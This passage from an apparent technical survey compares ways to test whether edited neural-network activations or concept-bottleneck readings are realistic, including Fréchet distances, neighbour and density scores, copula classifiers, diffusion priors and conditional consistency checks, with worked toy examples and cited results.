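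Unlike D², the Fréchet distance also measures movement in the original units, without dividing by the natural variance. If an edit moves a whole batch by 0.1 in a direction where the natural standard deviation is 0.01, the batch shifts by ten standard deviations, but this adds only 0.01 to the distance. Rescaling the activations so that every natural principal component has variance 1 raises the contribution to 100, but the rescaling again depends on good estimates of the small variances.

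Neither version can detect a difference that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. The four impossible combinations of the three sign readings have mean 0 and identity covariance, as do the four possible ones. A batch containing only the impossible combinations, in equal numbers, therefore has a Fréchet distance of exactly 0 from the natural activations. A single Gaussian that covers the gap between two clusters also has distance 0 from them if it matches their overall mean and covariance. *FLD+* (2024) discusses a test of this kind, with one Gaussian and a mixture of four. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) calls the image version a convenient Gaussian proxy for a distance between distributions.

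For example, the Gaussian activations that Finlayson and colleagues generated should have a Fréchet distance close to 0 from natural activations, apart from sampling error, even though later layers process the two very differently.

Sampling error can be large. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models to generate activations of two Llama models. They calculated Fréchet distances with 50,000 activations, one token per document, and included the distance between two natural samples.

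| Compared with natural activations | Llama 1B (2,048 coordinates) | Llama 8B (4,096 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|
| Another natural sample | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Best diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

Luo and colleagues describe their generated activations as "near-indistinguishable from real" ones, based on these distances and on plots of two principal components. The distances are more than twice the natural baseline, so the means and covariances don't match completely. Even if they did, the generated activations could still break rules that involve three or more coordinates.

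## Scores built on neighbours, learned densities and classifiers

A covariance matrix describes coordinates two at a time, so it can't reveal the impossible sign triples in the product example. The scores in this section can in principle detect implausible combinations of any number of values. However, a neighbour score needs natural activations close to the edited one, a learned density needs a lot of training data, and a classifier needs artificial activations that are hard to tell from real ones.

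### Distance to natural neighbours

The simplest neighbour score is the distance from an edited activation to the nearest activation in the reference set. In the product example, the impossible triple (1, 1, −1) differs from the possible triple (1, 1, 1) in one reading, so its distance to its nearest natural neighbour is 2. A possible triple has exact copies in the reference set, so its distance is 0. We can therefore use the score to detect the violation without knowing the rule.

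A nearest-neighbour score needs examples of what the rule allows, and rules that involve more readings allow far more combinations. If the product of 20 sign readings is always 1, there are 524,288 possible combinations, and a reference set of 2,000 activations contains at most 0.4% of them. A new natural combination then differs from its nearest neighbour in two readings about half the time and in four readings otherwise. An impossible combination usually differs in three, so no distance threshold separates the natural combinations from the impossible ones.

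Grant and colleagues define three more elaborate scores that use the reference activations around a point v.

The local PCA distance describes the data near each reference activation xᵢ as a flat surface. It takes the k nearest neighbours of xᵢ, runs PCA on them and keeps enough components to explain at least 95% of their variance. If Pᵢ is the projection onto those components, the score is

D_PCA(v) = minᵢ ‖(I − Pᵢ)(v − xᵢ)‖

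This works well when natural activations lie on a thin, curved surface. If they form a circle, the flat pieces are its tangent lines. None passes through the centre, so the centre gets a score equal to the radius. But the tangent lines extend forever, and every point outside the circle lies on one of them, so a point ten radii away would score 0. The written description by Grant and colleagues avoids this problem by using only the flat piece at the nearest reference activation, so it is better to implement than the printed formula.

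The local linear reconstruction error measures how well a weighted sum of v's k nearest neighbours can reproduce v:

D_LLR(v) = min ‖v − Σ wⱼxⱼ‖, where the weights wⱼ add up to 1

Grant and colleagues call this a convex combination, which would require weights of at least 0, but their formula allows negative weights, so the sum can extend beyond the neighbours. With more neighbours than coordinates, it can usually reach any point, and the error is then 0 apart from the effect of a small regularisation term. Even with non-negative weights, a hole surrounded by the neighbours would go undetected, since the centre of a circle is the average of two opposite points.

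Kernel density estimation places a small Gaussian bump on each of the n reference activations and adds up the bumps:

p̂(v) = 1/(nhᴰ) · Σ exp(−‖v − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

Here D is the number of coordinates and h is the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth. Grant and colleagues set h by a standard formula, Silverman's rule, or by cross-validation, and report −log p̂(v), so that higher values mean less natural. (The printed formula omits a constant, which shifts every score equally.)

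The next table applies these scores to the product example, assuming that real readings scatter slightly around 1 and −1 in every direction.

| Score | Possible triple | Impossible triple |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest neighbour | About 0 | About 2 |
| Local PCA distance | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error, negative weights allowed | About 0 | About 0 |
| Reconstruction error, no negative weights | About 0 | About 1.2 |
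| −log p̂, relative to a possible triple | 0 | About 18 |

The local PCA distance fails because the scatter around each possible triple extends in all three directions. All three components are needed to explain 95% of that scatter, so no direction is left in which to measure a residual. The kernel density result assumes 2,000 activations, for which Silverman's rule gives a bandwidth of 0.33. With a bandwidth of 1, the difference would shrink from about 18 to about 1.

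### Why Euclidean distance fails in a whole layer

These results come from three readings. A layer has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and Euclidean distance adds up the differences in all of them.

Suppose an activation has 512 coordinates with variance 1, where the first two form the narrow cloud and the others are independent. The squared distance between two natural activations is about 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 64. If an otherwise typical activation has the values (2, −2) in the first two coordinates, its squared distance from the cloud's centre in that plane is 8. The broken correlation therefore adds about 8 to a typical squared distance, which is an eighth of one standard deviation.

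The natural point (2, 2) is equally far from the centre and adds the same 8. This caused no problem with two coordinates, because (2, 2) has natural neighbours close by and (2, −2) has none. With 512 coordinates, the other 510 almost entirely determine which reference activation is nearest, and that activation's first two coordinates could be anything. The nearest of 2,000 reference activations is usually at a squared distance of about 840.

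Kernel density estimation has the same problem. In 512 dimensions with 2,000 activations, Silverman's rule gives a bandwidth of about 0.98 standard deviations. Even so, the nearest activation usually contributes far more to the sum than all the others, so the estimate is little more than a rescaled nearest-neighbour distance.

Rescaling every principal component to variance 1 before measuring distances helps a lot. The contribution of (2, −2) rises from 8 to 160, or 2.5 standard deviations of the distance between natural activations, while that of (2, 2) falls to about 4. But the rescaling depends on estimates of the smallest variances, with the same difficulties described for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance is also more sensitive to this violation, at 4.9 standard deviations, because the mean is a less noisy point of comparison than another activation. I'd use whole-layer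 neighbour distances mainly to look for holes, which the distance from the mean can't detect.

### Stored on-off patterns

A monitor can also store the on-off patterns of a layer's neurons and tolerate a few mismatches. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) tested such monitors on image classifiers. They stored a separate set of patterns for each class, taken from correctly classified training images.

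One of their monitors covered 21 neurons of a traffic-sign classifier and stored patterns for stop signs. When it required an exact match, it flagged 33% of the validation images, although the classifier was wrong on only 3.3%. When it allowed three mismatches, it flagged 4.6%, and the classifier was wrong on more than half of those. Cheng and colleagues point out that a warning always means the pattern is absent from the stored region. But as the exact-match result shows, that guarantee implies little when many natural patterns are missing from the training data.

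Tolerating mismatches can also make a monitor miss impossible concept edits. In the product example, a monitor that requires an exact match flags all four impossible sign triples. If it allows one mismatch, it accepts all four, because each is one sign flip away from a possible triple.

The monitor's data structure can handle only about 200 neurons in practice, so Cheng and colleagues monitor only those that most influence the predicted class. An edit could therefore change the other neurons without the monitor detecting it. Cheng and colleagues also count a neuron as on when its value is above 0, which suits layers that output exact zeros. For other layers, *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) mentions using the neuron's average value as the cut-off instead.

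### A classifier trained on shuffled copies

The dependence term compares how common a combination is with how common it would be if the coordinates were independent. A classifier can estimate it directly:

1. Make fake activations by shuffling each column of the reference table independently, as in the earlier argument about separate checks.
2. Train a classifier on equal numbers of real and fake activations to predict the probability h(z) that an activation z is real.
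3. For an edited activation, calculate the log odds, log[h(z) / (1 − h(z))]. Low values suggest an unnatural combination.

Real activations have density p(z), and the fakes have density Πpᵢ(zᵢ), the product of the marginal densities. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier outputs p / (p + Πpᵢ), so its odds are p / Πpᵢ. That ratio is the copula density c, and its logarithm is the dependence term. Huk, Steel and Dutta (2024) work out this connection in *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* and note that earlier researchers had estimated the same ratio without recognising it as a copula.

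In the product example, the four possible triples each have probability 1/4 among the real activations, and each of the eight triples has probability 1/8 among the fakes. The odds are therefore 2 for a possible triple and 0 for an impossible one. The classifier has to be flexible enough to learn this, because one that uses only single readings and products of pairs would do no better than guessing. The best possible classifier is right 75% of the time, since half the fakes are possible triples.

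Huk and colleagues draw the fakes from independent Gaussians instead of shuffling the data, because they think shuffling misrepresents the statistical properties of independent data. This gives them an unlimited supply of fakes. To match, they replace each real value with the standard Gaussian value of the same rank, which leaves the copula unchanged. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, their best version gave held-out images an average log copula density of 334, compared with 126 for a Gaussian copula, which models only pairwise correlations. Much of the dependence in those images evidently goes beyond pairwise correlations.

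### When the fakes are too easy

Shuffling breaks every dependence between an activation's coordinates at once, while a concept edit may break only one. If the coordinates of natural activations depend on each other in many ways, a classifier can recognise shuffled activations from a few obvious violations and learn little about the other dependences.

The average dependence term over natural activations measures how far apart the real and fake distributions are. For the narrow cloud, it is 1.16 natural-log units. Huk and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary classifier estimates failed when this gap exceeded about 20. Eighteen independent copies of the narrow cloud have only 36 coordinates in total, but their gap is about 21.

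With 256 copies, or 512 coordinates, the true log odds of a natural activation average 298. Setting one pair to (2, −2) lowers them to about 222, which is still overwhelming evidence that the activation is real rather than shuffled, so a cut-off at even odds would accept the edit. A threshold set from held-out natural activations could catch it if the log odds were exact, because natural values vary by only about 15. But a trained classifier is unlikely to estimate the log odds that precisely, because once it identifies nearly every fake correctly, further training on the remaining pairs barely reduces its loss.

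*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains a related failure with two one-dimensional Gaussians with means m and −m and variance 1. The true log odds at x are 2mx. If the two samples happen not to overlap, the classifier can always reduce its loss by making the slope steeper, so the estimated slope grows without limit. More data helps, but slowly. In a similar toy problem, *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly.

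That paper's solution is a series of intermediate distributions between the fake and the real one. A separate classifier compares each neighbouring pair, and their log odds are summed to estimate the log density ratio between fake and real. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier is trained on one pair of distributions but then applied to points from outside that pair, and proposes a single classifier with many classes instead. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that using a series of distributions still fails on datasets more complicated than handwritten digits.

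Huk and colleagues have a simpler remedy that suits activations well. They draw the fakes from a Gaussian with the same correlations as the real data, so the classifier has to learn only the dependence that the correlations leave out. Adding the known log ratio between the correlated and the independent Gaussian recovers the full dependence term. For an edited activation, it makes sense to report the two parts separately, because the Gaussian part flags (2, −2) and the classifier part flags an impossible sign triple. The classifier should have plenty to learn, since later layers processed the Gaussian activations of Finlayson and colleagues so differently from real ones.

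Another option is to shuffle only the coordinates or readings that the edit changes, moving them together as a block. The log odds then estimate how well that block fits the rest of the activation. This is closer to what we want to know about a concept edit, and the fakes are harder for the classifier to recognise.

### The Generative Latent Prior

Generative Latent Priors are diffusion models that Luo and colleagues trained to produce new samples from the distribution of Llama activations. Each learned from one billion activations of a single middle layer, collected while Llama processed web documents. The data excluded the first token position, so these models have no basis for judging first-token activations.

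Training mixes a natural activation z₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the activation itself, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. A network receives z_t and t and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. The squared error of this prediction is the diffusion loss. To generate a new activation, the model starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps until t = 0. The procedure does not assume that natural activations form an ellipse or that only pairs of coordinates matter.

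Besides using Fréchet distances and two-component plots, Luo and colleagues judged realism by the effect on Llama. They mixed natural activations half and half with noise, had their generative model remove the noise in 20 steps, and put the results back into Llama. Llama's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. Because this test starts from natural activations, it measures the quality of small repairs more than the realism of activations generated from scratch.

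The same procedure works on edited activations. Noise blurs the details of the edit, and the model replaces them with ones typical of natural activations. More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the edit. Luo and colleagues found that the procedure made steered text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept, as graded by a language model.

The size of the correction works as a realism score in the narrow cloud with half noise. An ideal model would, on average, move the unnatural point (2, −2) to about (0.4, −0.4) and the natural point (2, 2) to about (1.6, 1.6). Including the randomness of the noise, the typical size of the correction is 2.4 for the unnatural point and 1.0 for the natural one.

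In the layer with 512 coordinates, the violation's signal is again diluted. The model also changes natural activations, because it cannot fully recover the information that the noise destroys. The squared size of the correction is about 300 for natural activations, with a standard deviation of 19, and the violation adds only about 5. Averaging the correction over many noise samples before measuring its size removes most of the random part. The natural value falls to 44 ± 3, and the violation raises it by about 1.75 standard deviations. This is a considerable improvement, but not enough for a reliable test with a 1% false-alarm rate.

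Luo and colleagues suggest another score, the activation's own diffusion loss, but don't test it. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) provide some evidence for it in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*. They trained similar models on activations of ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences. As they steered activations more strongly, the average loss rose from 0.87 to 1.74, and one correction brought it back to 0.94. They kept each activation's length fixed, so the rise didn't come from a change in length.

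These averages don't show how reliably the loss identifies a single unnatural activation, or whether it responds to combinations or to extreme values along the steering direction. The drop after correction is even weaker evidence, because the same model made the correction and measured the result. When Hinjos and Urcelay applied the correction repeatedly without steering, it also made the proteins more hydrophobic, whatever their starting point. After they decoded the corrected activations into proteins and ran those through ESM-2 again, the new activations were no more typical than those obtained without the correction.

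Work on other diffusion models also gives reasons for caution. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, observe that a diffusion model may reconstruct unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, or better. They add a measure of how sensitive the model's internal features are to changes, which remains informative in such cases. They report an average AUROC about 6 percentage points above the strongest alternatives. According to *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026), detectors based on the path from noise to data often work poorly for flow-matching models, the type that Luo and colleagues use, because training these models favours straight, smooth paths, which unfamiliar inputs can also have.

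Some reconstruction errors hardly measure realism. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs an activation part of the way towards noise along the model's own path and back again, without adding random noise, and uses the reconstruction error to choose between text labels, such as toxic and non-toxic. If the path back were solved exactly, it would return every activation unchanged, natural or not, so the error comes from taking steps of finite size. The model learns a separate distribution for each text description, which a realism score could use. The models by Luo and colleagues pool all inputs, so an edited activation can score as natural under them even if it resembles the wrong class.

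### High density doesn't mean natural

Some generative models output a density for any input, but this density can be a very poor measure of realism. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the training photographs.

This can happen even when the density is exactly right. A Gaussian density is highest at the mean, where D² is 0, but natural activations with many coordinates are almost never close to the mean. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore test whether the density is close to the values natural inputs usually get, and flag inputs whose density is too high or too low. The test detected the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases.

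*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) offers another explanation, that generative models tend to give simple images high densities regardless of content. Correcting for an estimate of each image's complexity produced a competitive out-of-distribution detector. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise describes the failure as most likely when the new data are simpler than the training data.

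For concept edits, the more worrying problem is that ordinary values in some coordinates can compensate for a bad combination in others. In the layer with 512 coordinates, setting the first two to (2, −2) lowers the log density by about 79. Setting 158 of the independent coordinates to 0 raises it by the same amount on average. An edit that did both would have a typical density and pass the typicality test. Changing the independent coordinates wouldn't affect the dependence term, which would still reflect the broken correlation. This is a good reason to subtract the marginal log densities from the total rather than use the total alone.

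### Batches and single activations

The earth mover's distance and other batch comparisons measure whether a batch of edited activations is distributed like natural ones. Unlike the Fréchet distance, the earth mover's distance isn't limited to means and covariances. The batch of impossible sign triples, whose Fréchet distance was 0, has an earth mover's distance of 2, because every triple would have to flip one sign to become possible.

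Still, a batch can look natural when some of its members don't. Suppose a batch of 1,000 edited activations follows the narrow cloud, except for ten at (2, −2). Moving those ten back to the cloud adds at most about 0.03 to the average distance, while two natural samples of this size already differ by roughly 0.1. If the experiment's conclusion depends on one of those ten edits, a good batch result won't reveal the problem.

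Conversely, if an edit sends every activation to (2, 2), each result is an ordinary point, but the batch lacks the variety of natural activations, and its earth mover's distance from the cloud is about 2.9. This lack of variety matters if we want to know how the network behaves across many inputs, but much less if we want to interpret a single edit.

A two-sample test turns any batch comparison into a p-value. It pools the edited and natural activations, repeatedly divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the distance between the groups each time. The p-value is the share of divisions, counting the actual one, with a distance at least as large as that between the actual batches. The natural sample should come from inputs other than those that were edited. Otherwise it contains a close match for each edited activation, and the random divisions are no longer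 a fair comparison.

A classifier can supply the distance if we train it to separate edited from natural activations and measure its accuracy on new ones. With 500 new activations of each kind, chance alone gives an accuracy above 52.6% in only about 5% of cases. Unlike the classifier trained on shuffled copies, this one can use any difference between the batches, including the intended change of concept, so the natural sample should have the target concept values. Even then, an accuracy of 60% shows that the batches differ but not which edits are unnatural.

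For a set of edits, scoring each activation separately and then examining the distribution of scores is more informative. With a 1% threshold, about 10 false alarms would be expected among 1,000 edits. Fifty flags would be five times that number, which would suggest a problem with the editing method, and the individual scores would show which edits to examine first.

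## Checking the combination of concept readings

People who edit concepts usually work with a few dozen readings, which are much easier to check together than thousands of raw coordinates. Among 85 Gaussian readings, the broken correlation at (2, −2) would raise D² by 12 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 in a layer with 4,096 coordinates. The covariance is also easier to estimate. With 2,000 natural activations and 85 readings, the average D² of new natural activations is only about 5% too high.

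### Counting the combinations that occur

The animal photographs described earlier come from a dataset called Animals with Attributes 2, whose labels contain exactly 50 of the 2⁸⁵ possible combinations, one for each species. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the true attributes, and it identified the animal correctly every time. It couldn't have done so if two species had the same labels.

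Changing one attribute of a species nearly always gives a combination that isn't on this list. There are 50 × 85 = 4,250 such changes, and a change can produce another species' combination only if the two species differ in exactly one attribute. Among any 50 distinct yes-or-no vectors, at most 133 pairs differ in exactly one entry. Each pair accounts for two changes, so at least 3,984 of the changes, or 94%, match no species.

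Correcting a network's mistakes one at a time has the same problem. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ordinary concept bottleneck model got 97.9% of the individual attributes right on this dataset, and all 85 right on 80.3% of the photographs. The other photographs averaged about nine wrong attributes each, so correcting one still leaves about eight. If the network mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter and its readings match the otter's labels exactly, the first correction turns a familiar combination into an unfamiliar one.

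The same figures support counting combinations of readings rather than combinations of labels. A check that flagged every combination missing from the labels could flag up to 20% of unedited photographs. For the 112 bird attributes, the ordinary model got the whole combination right only 36.4% of the time, so the false-alarm rate could reach 64%. The labels also vary less than real birds do. Koh and colleagues call their own results optimistic because they assume that birds of one species always share the same attributes.

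With many concepts, most combinations of readings are too rare to count reliably. *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions* (Li, Mamouei and colleagues, 2022) counts only the concepts a user wants to change, within groups of similar patients. Its model predicts heart failure from British health records. Besides the chosen concepts, the model learns n yes-or-no variables that sort patients into at most 2ⁿ groups.

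Li and colleagues give a made-up example in which one group has about 225 patients with condition B but not A, 220 with neither, and ten with A. Adding B to a patient's record in this group is plausible, and adding A is less so. They let the user choose the threshold, but treat a combination with 0% prevalence as impossible for the group. That is too strict for a small group. If a combination is absent from 455 patients, its true frequency could still be as high as 0.66%, at 95% confidence.

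### Predicting each reading from the others

A conditional check predicts each reading from all the others and flags readings that differ from their prediction. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) uses a dataset of chest X-rays with 13 findings as concepts. Those findings have 8,192 possible combinations, but a conditional check needs only 13 small models, each predicting one finding from the other 12.

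This example uses three findings and invented counts. An opacity is a hazy or white area in the lung. For simplicity, suppose it has only two common causes, consolidation (air spaces filled with material such as pus) and edema (excess fluid).

| Opacity | Consolidation | Edema | X-rays out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 700 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 140 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 120 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 38 |
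| Yes | No | No | 2 |

A user takes an X-ray with an opacity and consolidation, and switches consolidation off. This leaves an opacity without a cause. For each finding, we can calculate how often it has its edited value when the other two have theirs:

- Of the 702 X-rays with neither consolidation nor edema, 2 have an opacity (0.3%).
- Of the 142 with an opacity but no edema, 2 have no consolidation (1.4%).
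- Of the 122 with an opacity but no consolidation, 2 have no edema (1.6%).

Opacity is the least consistent with the other findings, but all three percentages are low. The check can detect a conflict but can't identify which finding is wrong. Since the user deliberately removed the consolidation, opacity is the obvious finding to reconsider.

The lowest of these probabilities can serve as a score, with a threshold set on held-out natural readings.

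Continuous readings are better left unrounded, because reducing them to yes or no hides how extreme (2, −2) is. A regression of z₂ on z₁ predicts z₂ = 1.9 when z₁ = 2, with a residual standard deviation of 0.31, so a value of −2 is 12.5 standard deviations below the prediction.

### Pairwise tables and conditional checks

A simpler method is to make a co-occurrence table for every pair of concepts, which means 78 small tables for 13 findings. The tables reveal direct contradictions, such as the one in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), where a user switches off "Animal" but "Dog" stays on.

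But the tables don't detect the unexplained opacity, because every pair in the edited combination is common. In the invented counts, 122 X-rays have an opacity without consolidation, 142 have an opacity without edema, and 702 have neither consolidation nor edema.

Conditional checks have a different weakness, which is that they can accept a rare combination if each reading agrees with what the others predict. Suppose a bird's wings always match its tail in colour, its breast always matches its belly, and only one bird in 2,000 has grey wings and a yellow breast. A user makes the wings and tail grey and leaves the breast and belly yellow. The grey tail predicts grey wings and vice versa, and the yellow breast and belly predict each other in the same way, so every reading agrees with its prediction. A co-occurrence table for wing and breast colour would show that the combination is rare.

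This can easily happen when users edit related attributes as a group. Predicting each edited reading only from the readings the user didn't edit fixes this. In the example, the breast and belly would then predict yellow wings and a yellow tail.

| Conflict | Co-occurrence tables | Conditional check |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" without "Animal" | Detect it | Usually detects it |
| Opacity without a cause | Miss it | Detects it |
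| Impossible triple in the product example | Miss it | Detects it if the predictors can learn products |
| Grey wings and tail, yellow breast and belly | Detect it | Misses it unless it leaves out the other edited readings |

Both checks should learn the relationships from natural readings rather than by comparing the vectors that a network uses to represent its concepts, which can be misleading. Raman and colleagues tested several kinds of concept vectors on coloured digits, where each digit always had the same colour. Vectors from a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, failed to match digit and colour for 13% of the concepts. Comparing the labels directly gave the correct match for every concept.

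### Stochastic concept bottleneck models

An ordinary concept bottleneck model changes only the concepts that a user sets. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues train a network to predict a multivariate normal distribution over all the concept logits. If a user sets a warbler's primary colour to yellow, the model also raises the probability that its crown is yellow. The update uses the conditional formula that Hoffmann and colleagues later applied to existing models.

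That formula needs a logit for each corrected concept, but the user supplies only a yes or a no. The percentile rule can choose a bad logit. If the model's logit for a "yes" is already above the 95th percentile, the rule lowers it, and related concepts move the wrong way. A percentile far from the prediction can also shift the other concepts so much that the model's own predictions for them have little effect.

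Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the logits η′ that make the user's answers as likely as possible within a confidence region:

(η′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (η′ − μ) ≤ χ²

The left side is a squared Mahalanobis distance, where μ and Σ are the predicted mean and covariance of the corrected logits. The limit χ² is the 99th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per corrected concept. Each logit must also move towards the user's answer.

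Suppose the model predicts 0 for two logits with the covariance of the narrow cloud, and the limit is 9.21. If the user answers yes to both, the logits move to 3.0 and 3.0, but if the user answers yes and no, they move only to 0.48 and −0.48, because the two answers conflict. In an earlier example, setting these logits to 2 and −2 pushed a third concept to 4, whereas with the confidence region it moves only to 0.96.

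This limits how much a contradictory request affects the other concepts, but it doesn't reject the request, so someone still has to check whether the user's two answers are compatible. The final predictor still receives those answers as 1 and 0, and the model uses the limited logits only to update the other concepts.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues show in plots that their model gains more accuracy from the first few corrections than competing models do, on synthetic data, birds and small images in ten classes. On the bird data, the confidence region also worked better than the percentile rule. Hoffmann and colleagues, also using the bird data, correct the most uncertain concept first and report the area under the accuracy curve, which would be 1 if accuracy were perfect throughout.

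| Model | Species accuracy before corrections | Area for species | Area for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.4% | 0.955 | 0.9825 |
| Stochastic | 65.5% | 0.967 | 0.9870 |
| Covariance added afterwards | 68.4% | 0.968 | 0.9859 |
| Covariance added afterwards, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 0.9866 |

The stochastic model closes about a quarter of the ordinary model's gap to a perfect species score. Adding a covariance to an existing model does about as well. Training the covariance took 12 minutes, while training a stochastic model from scratch took more than two hours.

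These results depend on the corrections being right. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares perfect corrections with those from experts and language models in a synthetic decision-support task. An ordinary model's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 95.2% with at most one perfect correction per case, but only to 84.7% with corrections from a language model.

### Energy-based models

A normal distribution describes only pairwise dependence between logits. The model by Xu and colleagues can in principle learn more complicated rules. It uses neural networks to calculate an energy, a number that is low when an input x, a set of concepts c and a class y fit together:

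E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y)

The first two terms measure how well the class and the individual concepts fit the input. The last term measures how well all the concepts fit the class and one another. The weights are λ_c and λ_g. The probability of a combination is proportional to exp(−E). When a user fixes the values of some concepts, the model calculates the probabilities of the class and the remaining concepts given those values.

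On the bird photographs, before any corrections, this model got 97.3% of individual attributes right, only slightly more than the next-best model's 96.5%. But it got all 112 attributes right on 71.3% of photographs, compared with 39.6% for the next-best model. Models with similar accuracy on single concepts can therefore differ greatly in how well they predict combinations.

The energy-based model still had the most accurate concepts no matter how many the user corrected. But it was worse at predicting the class than the ordinary model and a concept embedding model, so a more coherent set of readings doesn't guarantee a better final answer. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower class accuracy to the stricter bottlenecks of the other two models, which let a few correct concepts have a large effect on the class.

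The global energy could also serve as a realism score for an edited combination, though Xu and colleagues don't test it that way.

### Exclusive groups, hierarchies and causal graphs

Later models let people state some of the rules themselves.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a matrix of zeros and ones, supplied by the user, to set which concepts may influence which others. The network has no connections where the matrix has a zero. For concepts that exclude each other, such as a bird's 11 tail colours, a softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only 11 of the 2,048 yes-or-no patterns for those colours are valid. The softmax doesn't guarantee a valid pattern, because two colours can each have a probability of 0.5. It also has no effect on conflicts between groups, such as tail and wing colour.

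In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, when a user switches off "Animal", the model also switches off "Dog" and every other concept it places under "Animal" in its hierarchy. This prevents the contradiction of "Dog" staying on without "Animal". The same contradiction arises if a user switches on "Dog" while "Animal" is off, so a check should cover both directions.

In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) arrange the concepts in a causal graph. The model calculates each concept from its direct causes, using weights that depend on the input. An algorithm proposes the graph from data, and a language model with access to background documents resolves the links whose direction the data don't determine. De Felice and colleagues report that their model needed fewer corrections than other models to improve the accuracy of downstream concepts.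 *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) converts a causal graph into a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that can calculate the effects of an intervention exactly.

Following a causal graph can make a combination less realistic. Suppose a user removes smoke from a scene with a fire. Smoke doesn't cause fire, so a causal model leaves the fire burning. This correctly predicts what would happen if someone cleared the smoke, but fire without smoke may be rare in the training photographs. A stochastic model would also lower the probability of fire, giving a more typical combination. The conditional distribution is therefore the relevant one for judging realism, even where the causal answer is correct.

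### Rare combinations that are true

Li and colleagues consider it less plausible to add heart failure to a young patient's record, because heart failure almost always occurs at older ages. But some young people have it, and a doctor who adds it to a 25-year-old's record may be correcting a real mistake.

The score measures how well the combination of readings matches the network's training data. The doctor's correction can be right even if that data included almost no similar patients. A flag is then a reason to be cautious about the network's new prediction, but not to undo the correction. If records of other young patients with heart failure exist, running the network on them would show what activations it produces and whether its predictions are accurate.

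The objection does identify a weakness in calibration. A false-alarm rate of 1% is an average over all natural inputs. If young people with heart failure make up 0.5% of patients, a check could flag every one of them and still meet the 1% limit. A separate threshold for young patients would help if there were enough of them to calibrate it.

Models that update the other concepts may also replace a true but unusual reading with a typical one. When Marcou and colleagues began correcting attributes on the animal photographs, the overall quality of the concept predictions fell slightly before it recovered, both with an ordinary stochastic model and with their extension of it. They don't establish the cause, but the result shows that using a correction to update other concepts can make the predictions for those concepts worse.

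### What the readings leave out

Because readings omit most of the activation, they may describe an ordinary grizzly bear while the rest of it still fits an otter.

The models by Marcou and colleagues show how this can affect the output. Their final predictor receives both the concepts and residual variables, which can carry any other useful information. The researchers kept only 22 of the 112 bird attributes and compared models with 20 and 500 residual variables. With 500 and no special training, correcting more and more attributes left species accuracy almost unchanged, even though the concept readings improved about as much as in the other versions. The predictor was evidently relying on the residual variables instead.

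Their remedy has two parts. The model treats concepts and residual variables as one multivariate normal distribution, so a correction also updates the residual variables. Training also penalizes the model for misidentifying the species after all the attributes have been corrected. With this penalty, the model responded strongly to corrections even with 500 residual variables. However, Marcou and colleagues point out that a correction can still barely move the residual variables, because the predicted covariance for a single image may be small even when concepts and residual variables vary together from one image to the next.

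Even without residual variables, a concept value doesn't determine an activation. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that concept bottleneck models don't define how the internal representation should be distributed when a concept is present or absent, which is why people use percentiles. So an edit whose concept readings pass still needs an activation-level score, preferably one fitted to natural activations with similar readings.

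## Testing a score on planted unnatural combinations

A threshold set on held-out natural activations controls how often a score raises a false alarm, but it doesn't show that the score detects anything. We could calibrate a random number generator to flag 1% of natural activations, and it would flag 1% of the unnatural ones too. To measure what fraction of unnatural activations a score catches, we need examples we already know are unnatural.

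We can't use real concept edits as known examples of unnatural combinations, because we don't yet know whether their results are natural. Researchers therefore plant artificial cases in which each value is ordinary but the combination is unnatural. They have done this in data tables, in activations assembled from learned features, and in pathways hidden inside language models.

### Dependency outliers in tables of data

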